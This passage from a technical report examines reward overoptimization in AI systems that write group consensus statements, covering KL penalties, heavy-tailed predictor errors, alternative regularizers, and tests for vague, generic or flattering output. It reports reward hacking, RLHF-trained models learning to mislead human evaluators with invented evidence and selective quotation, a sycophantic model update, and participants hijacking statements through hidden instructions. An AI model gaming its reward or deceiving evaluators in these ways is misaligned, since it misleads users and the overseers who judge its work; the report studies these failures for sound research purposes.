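That is less than the 1.84 nats that choosing the best of 16 drafts can produce, yet anyone who read a few of the statements would notice the change. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a tiny, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behavior while keeping the KL divergence small.

A small error in the predictor is enough to raise the phrase's frequency from 20% of statements to 90%. That increase multiplies the odds of the phrase by 36, which requires a bonus of $\beta\ln 36$ under the solution formula, or 0.36 points at $\beta=0.1$. In the Bradley-Terry model, this bonus corresponds to a prediction that 59% of people will prefer a statement with the phrase to the same statement without it. If the true figure is 50%, the prediction is off by only nine percentage points.

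The penalty depends on how unusual a text is for the reference model, not on how wrong the predictor is about that text. Raising a phrase's frequency from one statement in a thousand to 90% of statements would add 5.9 nats of KL divergence, whether people loved the phrase or hated it.

For the same reason, the penalty preserves the reference model's faults. Suppose 95% of its statements are bland and 5% make a specific proposal, and the predictor correctly scores the specific ones 0.2 points higher. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal generator under the objective still writes bland statements 72% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no score can introduce a kind of statement the reference model never writes. The formula multiplies the score's effect by that statement's probability, which is zero. A lower $\beta$ would make specific statements more common, but it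 would also give the predictor's errors more influence. Fine-tuning the reference model on specific statements before reinforcement learning is probably safer.

### When a few errors are enormous

A predictor might also overrate a few very rare statements by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when a KL penalty protects against this. They write predicted endorsement as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is actual endorsement and $X$ is the predictor's error. A quantity $Y$ has a *heavy-tailed* distribution if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

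$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(Y>x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose the predicted endorsement of the reference model's statements is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then one can prove that for any target $M$ and any limit $\varepsilon>0$, some generator has an average predicted endorsement above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. If actual endorsement is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), any gain in its average over the reference model's shrinks to zero as the divergence goes to zero. A generator can therefore reach any average predicted endorsement with almost no KL penalty and almost no improvement in actual endorsement.

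The proof chooses a high score $t$, raises the model's probability of scoring above it to about $1/t$, and otherwise leaves the model's writing unchanged. The table applies this to a reference model whose statements score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$.

| Score $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Gain in average predicted endorsement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
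| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays the same. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the recipe also gains about 1 point, but the KL divergence is 0.94 nats at $t=100$ and 0.99 nats at $t=1{,}000$, so aiming for rarer statements does not reduce it.

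Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring counterpart. If actual endorsement and the errors are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and if actual endorsement has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises actual endorsement without limit. (The proof also needs predicted endorsement to have a continuous distribution.)

The heavy-tail theorem shows that these generators exist, but not that training would find one. The team thinks training with a fixed $\beta$ would more likely increase both predicted endorsement and divergence, and it worries more about setups that hold divergence at a target. The team also found no clear sign of heavy tails when it tested two open reward models. One reward model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for texts that this reward model overrated found little to exploit, since writing the best one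 1% of the time would have added about 0.02 points while increasing divergence by 13 nats.

An operator can remove the danger by capping the reward. The team warns that a cap distorts training when the true values can be huge, as with profits from trading stocks. Ratings on a 7-point scale can't be huge, so the operator can cap the reward with little distortion by converting predictor scores to expected ratings between 1 and 7. The cap wouldn't help with C or the stock phrase, because the predictor overrates both by modest amounts.

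Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on the true reward. In their example, $V$ is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of $V$, but nearly all the highest predictions are for middling statements. Harder selection therefore can't raise actual endorsement past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1.) A predictor that is accurate on very popular and very unpopular statements but erratic on the ones in between would have this flaw.

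### Alternatives to the standard penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can follow a faulty score, but it "does not repair the proxy itself", as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it. Researchers have proposed many other restraints, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most fall out of use by the next generation of models, while the KL penalty remains the most popular. None of the studies below tried its method on consensus statements.

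| Method | How it restrains training | Main evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of predictors | Takes the lowest of several predictors' scores, or lowers the score when they disagree | Four-predictor ensembles still overoptimized in simulations | Training and running several predictors |
| Pessimistic preference training | Discourages statements that the data cover poorly | A mathematical guarantee | One changed line in an existing method |
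| Chi-squared penalty | Makes rare statements much more expensive | Better results than the usual penalty in four settings, one with a language model | An extra network to estimate the divergence |
| Behavior-supported regularization | Gives the lowest possible value to tokens unlike the predictor's training data | Highest gold score of six methods in simulations | Very little |
| Gradient regularization | Steers training away from scores that small changes to the generator would upset | Better results than a KL penalty on chat and maths | Slower updates, though writing the texts takes far longer |

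Ensembles help when predictors make different mistakes. If four predictors score one statement 5, 5, 5 and 1 and another 4, 4, 4 and 4, the averages are equal, but the lowest-score approach ranks the second higher. If all four overrate polish, their agreement hides the error. Dai, Chen and colleagues suspect in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) that shared errors of this kind explain why ensembles failed in their simulations. With five group members and four predictors, a cautious operator could be optimizing the lowest of 20 numbers, which would probably favor text that no one could object to.

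**Chi-squared divergence** measures the distance from the reference model differently:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence omits the logarithm, so large probability ratios count for much more. Raising a phrase from 0.1% to 20% of statements produces a KL divergence of 0.88 nats, less than the 1.15 for the stock phrase. The chi-squared divergence is 39.6 for the rare phrase and 3.1 for the stock phrase. A chi-squared penalty should therefore be better at keeping out rarities like C, but it offers no special protection against overuse of a common phrase.

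Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that this divergence limits the harm from a faulty reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between predicted and actual endorsement among the reference model's statements, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{actual gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{predicted gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), explains that Laidlaw and colleagues therefore set the strength of the penalty in proportion to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so that a worse predictor gets a stronger penalty.

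The guarantee is weak at realistic correlations. With normal scores and $r=0.7$, a generator that matched the best of 4 drafts would be guaranteed a gain of 0.31 standard deviations, but one that matched the best of 16 would be guaranteed none. At the correlation of 0.18 estimated earlier from Bakker and colleagues' participants, even matching the best of 2 guarantees no gain. These are worst-case bounds, so the true gain could be much higher.

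**Pessimistic preference training** adds the same divergence to a method that has no separate predictor. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) changed one line of DPO and proved that the amount of data the modified method needs depends on how well the data cover the generator one hopes to match, rather than every possible generator. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as primarily theoretical.

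The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues show that the same guarantee is impossible for general preferences. This matters for groups because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. DPO also has no step for aggregating preferences, so someone would have to combine the members' preferences into group preferences first.

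**Behavior-supported regularization** tries to keep the generator to text that the predictor can score reliably. Dai and colleagues trained the predictor to score texts and to estimate how likely each token was in its training texts. During reinforcement learning, tokens without support in those texts get the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their normal values.

In their simulations, predictors chose the better of two answers 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1% otherwise. The method kept the gold score rising at divergences where KL-penalized training had already begun to overoptimize. The team also tested a method that caps the predicted score. The predicted score stayed steady, but the gold score kept changing.

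Consensus statements are difficult because each question is new, and the team acknowledges that an unfamiliar prompt may have no answer that the training data support. A statement about a local bypass might need place names that the predictor has never seen. The method could penalize the statement for using them, while a stock phrase full of familiar words would not be penalized.

**Gradient regularization** has the best results in Ackermann and colleagues' table. It adds only 0.09 seconds to an update, while generating the texts takes over 7 seconds. It is based on the idea that exploiting a reward model often takes a precise trick, whose score collapses if the text changes slightly. The team warns that the method could favor a wrong answer whose score is stable. Bland reassurance may be such an answer, since it scores about the same however one words it.

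An operator who has to choose could start with a KL penalty and a ceiling on the reward, which require few resources, and try gradient regularization next. If any of these methods improves simulated scores, it is worth testing with participants, but the simulated scores can't replace that test.

### A consensus generator trained on other rewards

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment that did train a consensus generator by reinforcement learning. It used Llama 3.1 8B with questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's data. The aim was to stop participants from hijacking the statement with instructions hidden in their opinions. For each prompt the generator wrote six candidates, and over 4,500 training steps it learned from the sum of three rewards:

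- **Format:** 1 point for putting the reasoning and the consensus view under the right headings.
- **Similarity:** up to about 1 point for being closer in meaning to a reference statement, written without any attack, than to the average of 3,000 other consensus statements.
- **Majority:** 1 point if the statement took the majority's side.

Adding this training to the other defenses reduced the share of statements that changed position under attack from 41.6% to 20.2%. Without an attack, the full set of defenses still changed the position of about 15% of statements. A classifier judged the positions, and no participants rated the statements, so the experiment provides no evidence about actual endorsement.

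These rewards avoid some of the problems described above. They have no endorsement predictor to exploit, and no statement can earn much more than 3 points, which rules out heavy tails. Subtracting the similarity to an average statement also lowers the reward for text that would suit any group.

The KL penalty probably did little to constrain the model. Its $\beta$ was 0.05, so under the solution formula one extra point of reward multiplies a statement's odds by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. The limited number of training steps must have constrained the model much more.

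The rewards also allow new shortcuts. Similarity in meaning depends heavily on subject matter, so a statement can score well by mentioning the right topics while getting the relationship between them wrong. The statement is also compared with another model's text, so the best match repeats that text's omissions. The generator has to list each participant's position before writing the statement, but nothing checks that it uses the list. Gudiño-Rosero notes that a model may satisfy the final reward without following the intended reasoning.

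The training also left out groups whose correct result was "ambiguous", because including them made the rewards unstable. A generator rewarded only for choosing a side may choose one even for an evenly split group.

The majority reward creates the most serious problem for a system meant to find common ground, because in a group split three to two, a statement that ignores the two can earn the full point. Only the similarity reward favors including their views. An auditor could check for this by changing the minority's reasons but not their positions and seeing whether the statement changes.

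## Detecting hedged and generic statements

People may broadly endorse a statement because it contains very little that anyone could object to. A *hedged statement* avoids taking a position, so people who disagree can all accept it. A *generic statement* would score about as well with any group, whatever its members wrote. A statement can be both, but the two problems need different tests. "Some of us worry about pollution and others about journey times, and both concerns deserve attention" is hedged, though it may fit one group closely. "Lower the limit outside schools to 20 mph" is a definite proposal, but it is generic if nearly every group would accept it, because a system could then produce it without using anyone's opinion.

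Researchers have measured vagueness in consensus statements directly, but only in statements that people wrote or that a system picked from a few drafts. The effects of heavier optimization have been predicted but not yet measured.

### Why endorsement can reward vagueness

Each specific commitment gives someone a reason to object. Suppose that any member has a 5% chance of finding a given commitment unacceptable, independently of the other members. A statement with one commitment then suits everyone 77% of the time in a group of five, 36% in a group of 20 and 0.6% in a group of 100. With three commitments, the figure for five people drops to 46%. In a more diverse group, where each member has a 20% chance of objecting, even a single commitment suits all five only 33% of the time. (Real objections cluster, because someone who rejects 20 mph limits will probably reject speed cameras too. The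 true figures would therefore fall more slowly.)

The aggregation rule determines how much one objection lowers a statement's score. The table gives made-up agreement ratings, from 1 to 7, for two statements. The specific one is "Cut the limit outside every school to 20 mph and put speed cameras there." The vague one is "Speed limits should balance safety with the needs of drivers."

| Group | Statement | Ratings | Mean | Lowest |
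|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed | Specific | 7, 7, 6, 6, 3 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Mostly agreed | Vague | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Divided | Specific | 7, 6, 6, 3, 2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Divided | Vague | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The lowest-score rule picks the vague statement for both groups. The average picks the specific statement for the first group and the vague one for the second, even though three of the second group's five members prefer the specific one. A Schulze election, which the Habermas Machine uses, would pick the specific statement for both groups, because the majority decides when there are only two candidates. This makes the Habermas Machine less prone to vagueness, but it leaves two members with a statement they dislike.

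Group size matters mostly under the lowest-score rule. A commitment that annoys 5% of people lowers the average by the same amount in a group of 20 as in a group of 20,000, but the larger group is almost certain to include someone who hates it.

These scores are the members' real reactions, so even a perfect predictor would lead to the same choices. If a predictor overrated the vague statement by one point for everyone, selecting by average score would also pick that statement in the first group.

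### What researchers expect and what they have measured

Tessler and colleagues worry that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, and Li and colleagues expect training on predicted Community Notes scores to lead quickly to a "safe, bland optimum". Neither team tested its prediction. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) also lists promoting generic, insubstantial content as a risk of using language models to find text that appeals across divides.

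Both teams suggest remedies that are also untested. Li and colleagues would add a reward for novelty in style, framing or research, but a platitude can also be novel. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would help an auditor find where a specific proposal was dropped. But the later rounds would still have to reconcile many positions, so they might produce bland statements anyway.

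The best measurement so far contradicts the simple story about incentives. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in concrete cases. For each case, a rater answers two questions: whether the text supports the proposed action and whether it opposes it. The answers combine into a judgment of 1 (supports), 0 (opposes) or 0.5 (both or neither). If $\bar{x}_j$ is the average judgment on case $j$, the ambiguity score over $m$ cases is

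$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 4\,\bar{x}_j\,(1-\bar{x}_j)$$

For example, the speed-limit statement from the 2022 system said that current limits were appropriate and that enforcement should be stricter near pedestrians. Suppose ten readers judge whether this statement supports or opposes each of three proposals. All ten think it supports cameras outside a school, so that proposal scores 0. They split evenly on a 20 mph limit there, which scores 1. Two think it supports moving traffic police from town centers to motorways and eight think it opposes this, which scores 0.64. The statement's ambiguity score is the average of the three, 0.55.

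Dong and colleagues scored the ambiguity of 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine, on eight questions of UK policy, using 30 simulated raters and 60 cases per question. They looked at the 203 deliberation rounds that began with at least one member on each side. For the more ambiguous statements, fewer participants chose "strongly agree" and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed changed little. If vagueness caused this pattern, it would lower the average rating without winning over opponents, and selection based on accurate predictions would favor clearer statements.

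However, differences between the groups could be the cause. A group with deep disagreements may get a vaguer statement and also agree less strongly with any statement. The data would then look the same even if vagueness might be helping. An operator could settle this by writing a specific and a vague version of the same compromise and showing them to different members of the same groups.

The simulated raters are another weakness. Language models generated them from only the question and the statements, and one simulated rater of statements on British prison policy was a homeowner in Michigan. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, scores from simulated and real raters had a rank correlation of 0.48, so the simulated scores are useful but far from interchangeable with real ones.

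The team also studied four public consultations on the platform Polis, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. If ambiguity helps a statement appeal to both opinion groups, more ambiguous statements should get more support from whichever group likes them less. None of the consultations showed this relationship consistently, and in the one on energy, more ambiguous statements tended to get less of that support. People wrote these statements, so the results are evidence about what voters like rather than about what an optimizer would find.

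Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, study a setting closer to optimization, with students as the generator. They asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, and offered a $50 bonus for the policies with the most predicted support. GPT-4.1 predicted how each of 90 people would react, based on interviews with them. Some students could also hear those people's reasons, while a control group saw only the numbers.

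Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. The control group's policies scored lower for overall quality (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.053), mainly because they acknowledged opposing views less often. One control participant described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Yet the two groups had similar specificity scores, 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. These figures average over all of a student's drafts, so they can't show whether specificity fell as support rose. Nobody asked the 90 interviewees what they thought of the results.

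Broad agreement doesn't require vague text. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a process in which about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on joint demands to world leaders. At least 90% on each side endorsed all five demands. They ranked the call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first, ahead of a much less specific call to recognize both sides' trauma. Peacebuilders reach agreement more easily than the general public, but the example also supports collecting rankings, because approval rates alone would barely have separated the five demands.

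The heavier optimization described earlier didn't always produce vague statements either. A token-level search that optimized for the least satisfied member produced a flat "no" to a question that had split the group.

### Leaving out opinions and swapping them

Bakker and colleagues tested for generic text by generating some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions. All five members then rated each statement without knowing whose opinion was missing. For each statement, the team compared the median ratings of the included and excluded members. Excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), while their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower (−0.05 to 0.25). The gap in agreement was significantly larger than the gap in quality ratings (p = 0.0036).

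A purely generic statement would produce no gap in agreement, so the system was clearly using what people wrote. The quality ratings help rule out the possibility that excluded members were simply harsher raters. But the test leaves several problems undetected:

- It gives an average. If half the statements were closely tailored and half were generic, the gap could still be 0.47.
- It doesn't measure commitment. An included member may agree more because the statement mentions their worry about pollution, even if it proposes nothing to reduce pollution.
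- Leaving out someone whose views another member shares may not change the statement, which makes a well-tailored system look generic. In a group of 100, leaving out one person would rarely change anything.

An operator can learn more by repeating the test at several levels of optimization, such as a single draft, the best of 16 and the best of 64. If the gap shrinks as the best draft is chosen from a larger pool, that suggests selection is favoring generic drafts. With a margin of error like Bakker and colleagues', halving a gap of 0.47 would be a change of only 1.25 standard errors, so detecting it would take roughly four times as many ratings at each level.

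Swapping whole groups should produce a larger effect. The procedure, which is an inference from the left-out-opinion test, goes like this.

1. Choose pairs of groups that answered the same question but had noticeably different opinions.
2. Generate and select a statement for each group in the usual way.
3. Show every participant both statements in random order, without revealing which group each one came from.
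4. Count how often people prefer their own group's statement. A figure near 50% means that the statements are interchangeable.
5. Repeat with statements from the reference model, and compare the two figures.

For a quick first pass, an auditor can use the predictor to score both statements for each person. The auditor should compare the two scores for the same person, since scores for different people may not be comparable. The Habermas Machine's public data are well suited to this, since between 36 and 41 groups completed deliberations on each of the eight questions that Dong and colleagues used. However, two groups can have good reason to agree. If both want lower limits near schools, a result of 50% may only mean that their statements are rightly similar, so the auditor should read a few pairs before concluding that the system is at fault.

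### Asking readers what a statement commits the group to

Hedged text can pass both of those tests, because a statement can mention everyone's particular concerns and still propose nothing. To detect hedging, an operator has to find out what people think the statement would permit or rule out. Dong and colleagues' measure works with real readers, which is how they used it for their university policies.

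1. Collect 15 to 20 concrete actions that someone might actually propose in answer to the question. Dong and colleagues had a language model compare two statements and invent actions that fit one but violate the other, which is a good way to find the distinctions that matter.
2. Recruit readers with mixed views who weren't in the group. Ask them to apply the statement as a referee applies rules, setting aside whether they like it.
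3. For each action, ask whether the statement supports it and, separately, whether the statement opposes it.
4. Calculate the ambiguity score, and report cases where readers disagreed separately from cases where most readers couldn't tell.
5. Score the reference model's statement on the same actions, since the scores mean nothing without a comparison.

The separate reporting in step 4 matters because the formula counts a statement as ambiguous when it doesn't address an action. A precise statement about schools would get the maximum score on a proposal about motorways if every reader answered "neither". The list should therefore exclude actions that fall outside the question.

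Dong and colleagues paid each of 300 participants $6 to judge 20 cases under two policies, so testing 20 texts cost about $1,800 in payments. Fewer judgments may be enough. With simulated raters on the same policies, a ranking from ten cases and ten raters had a correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking, although real people are probably noisier.

For a quicker check, a reader can score each statement on the scale that Ravi and colleagues adapted from research on legislation. A statement gets 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for a specified parameter and 3 for several parameters that depend on each other. The 2022 speed-limit statement would probably get a 1. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely with the human coders (a kappa of 0.90), but the test used only 12 statements, which the coders had also used to refine the instructions. Scores also depend on the topic. Students' policies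 were much more specific on the minimum wage, which is set as a number, than on hiring, so scores should be compared only between statements on the same question.

The operator can check whether members agreed to the same thing by asking the two whose initial positions were furthest apart to name, separately, one action the statement requires and one it rules out. Outside readers can't provide this information. If both members rated the statement a 6, but one expects 20 mph zones and the other expects no new limits, their ratings are genuine but they have agreed to different policies.

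The operator should also keep the full distribution of ratings. Bakker and colleagues reported that on 40.8% of initially divided questions, a statement from their full system got at least slight agreement from everyone. This percentage is a reasonable measure of common ground, but it wouldn't change if every "strongly agree" turned into "somewhat agree", the shift Dong and colleagues found with ambiguous statements.

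### Counting hedges and tracking length

Counting hedged and generic phrases takes little compute, so an operator can do it for every statement. The operator could list phrases such as "where appropriate", "a balanced approach", "consider" and "some people feel", count them per 100 words, and compare the optimized generator with the reference model on the same questions. A sudden rise is a reason to read the statements, but the count doesn't measure vagueness itself, since a firm proposal can contain "may" and a statement can be empty without using any phrase on the list.

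More elaborate text measures have similar problems. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) applies two to the wording that groups agreed on. One averages published 1-to-5 ratings of how concrete each word is. Dong and colleagues tried the same word ratings on their university policies and found almost no relationship between the ratings and how much people disagreed about what the policies meant.

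The other measure, *propositional idea density*, is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions per ten words. "We support a fair, balanced and proportionate approach" scores 6.3, while "Lower the limit outside every school to 20 mph" scores 3.3. The measure may be useful for other purposes, but here it gives the platitude the higher score.

Asking a language model to rate vagueness isn't a safe substitute. In Dong and colleagues' university test, such ratings were only weakly related to real disagreement. The team then wrote some policies that sounded vague but had clear consequences, and others that sounded precise but depended on a contested term. The models ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Because the team wrote these policies to mislead the models, the result is weak evidence about typical statements, but optimizing a generator could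 produce statements that exploit the same weakness.

Overoptimization can make statements shorter or longer. Tessler and colleagues predict short statements, while the student quoted above hid the meaning by adding words. Another student in the same study concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". An auditor should therefore investigate any large difference in length from the reference model's statements on the same questions. A minimum length is a weak safeguard. The 2025 *Generative Social Choice* imposed minimum lengths of 8 and 10 on two data sets to keep out empty statements, but its prompt's instructions to give a single clear stance in great detail and not to list viewpoints probably did more. Its 2023 predecessor of the same name addressed the problem in the definition of representation. It rejected a version in which several statements could each represent part of a person's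 view, because that would favor "vague, inoffensive statements".

None of these measures should go into the score that the system optimizes. A generator that loses points for the listed phrases can learn to hedge with different ones, and the operator then has no reliable way to detect the hedging.

### A measured case of disappearing answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, and the model largely stopped giving answers. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the model answered. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

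Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but the token limit may simply have cut off the answer. The model had to put its answer at the end of a response of at most 256 tokens, and the reward kept increasing with length, so responses grew until they reached the limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two explanations. Sahoo and Shenk leave that test for later work, and their result comes from a single training run.

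The parallel with consensus statements is also loose. Sahoo and Shenk's reward was a fixed formula that gave no credit for commitment, whereas an endorsement predictor learns from people, some of whom strongly agree with specific proposals. The experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can remove the useful part of a text while the reward rises. It also illustrates the danger of using a monitoring score that resembles the reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a score to detect text that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length and ended up near its maximum for nearly every response.

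If consensus statements no longer include proposals, operators should first check for truncation, because the length limit may be cutting off the last sentence.

### Separating qualified compromises from hedges

Qualifications can be essential to a compromise. A group may accept 20 mph limits outside schools only because the statement exempts main roads, and a system that penalized every "except" would destroy that agreement. Some points may also be worth leaving open on purpose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that diplomats draft open clauses so that states with different interests can sign, and argues that fixing a clause's meaning can break up the coalition behind it. Dong and colleagues add that open wording lets rules adapt to unforeseen circumstances. They also cite the 1995 Quebec sovereignty referendum, which failed by about one percentage point on a question that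 left doubt about what a "yes" would authorize.

The case test can separate a qualification from a hedge. Compare "Lower the limit outside schools to 20 mph, except on main roads" with "Lower the limit outside schools to 20 mph where appropriate." Both are weaker than the plain proposal. Asked about a school on a main road, readers of the first version should agree that the limit doesn't apply. Readers of the second will probably split according to what they think is appropriate. A useful qualification changes readers' answers in the same direction, while a hedge makes them disagree. (This assumes that readers know which roads count as main roads. If they don't, the exception needs a definition.)

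When there isn't time to recruit readers, two other signs can help an auditor tell a real qualification from a hedge. A real qualification usually answers an objection that a member wrote, so the auditor can trace it to an opinion. It also leaves the statement incompatible with at least one proposal made in the group, since a statement compatible with all of them wouldn't settle anything.

A statement that deliberately leaves a question open fails the case test, so it needs a different check. The operator shows each of the two opposed members how the other interprets the statement and asks both to rate it again. If their ratings stay about the same, they have knowingly agreed to leave the question open, and the statement should say so, ideally with who will decide it and when. If the ratings fall sharply, the original agreement depended on a misunderstanding. A statement of shared values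 may be worth publishing with questions left open, but a council that has to set a speed limit would need the group to settle them first.

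## Detecting flattering and misleading statements

A hedged statement can win endorsement by giving people nothing to object to, but a specific statement can also win it by pleasing or misleading its readers. A *flattering statement* may praise the group, echo each member's phrases or claim more agreement than there was.

A consensus statement for the three participants who gave their opinions on speed limits might read, "After a thoughtful discussion, we all agree that lower limits around schools save lives." Only one participant had mentioned schools, and there was no discussion, because they wrote their opinions separately. The sentence would still pass most tests for hedging. If the other two participants like it anyway, their high ratings are genuine, and predicted and actual endorsement rise together. This isn't overoptimization as defined earlier, and collecting more ratings won't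 reveal the false claims.

The evidence for this problem comes from general-purpose assistants and from Community Notes. Applying it to consensus statements is an inference.

### What happened with general assistants

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's habit of telling users what they want to hear. To look for its source, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

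The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored an answer endorsing the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers had an advantage, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, although the mistaken beliefs weren't their own. Group members who rate a statement about their own views have more reason to be biased.

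Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made an assistant less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat them. The two tests started from different models, so the optimization method may not explain the difference.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning and asked people to decide whether the answers were correct, to measure how the training affected human judgment. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes for each computer program.

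| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence, quote selectively and argue more consistently for wrong answers. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the exact figures probably won't apply to other systems.

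OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Its training included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

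Tests based on approval didn't catch the sycophancy in OpenAI's update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. Operators of consensus systems could similarly let an experienced reader stop a release despite high endorsement ratings.

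### Newer evidence that the preference is weak

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) found that people prefer agreement less strongly than these cases might suggest. A language model graded how much the answers in three data sets validated what the user had said. The last column covers moral or interpersonal claims on which people substantially disagree, since these are most like a divisive policy question. It gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

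| Data set | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on contested moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 14.7 points |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 19.6 points |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries, chosen to study diverse values) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 3.3 points |

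Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because it appeared where the user was right. On moral claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena users still favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favored disagreement. This difference is encouraging for operators who recruit varied raters, but the raters may not be the reason for it, because the data sets also differ in their questions and instructions.

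Heavy optimization can make a feature much more common even when people prefer it only slightly. Leaving out ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. In the earlier stock-phrase example, reinforcement learning with a predicted preference of 59% and a $\beta$ of 0.1 raised the phrase from 20% of statements to 90%. With Community Alignment's figure of 52.5%, the same training would raise it to about 40%. Here the predictor would be right about what people prefer, unlike in the stock-phrase example.

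Two more of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results concern the design of a consensus system:

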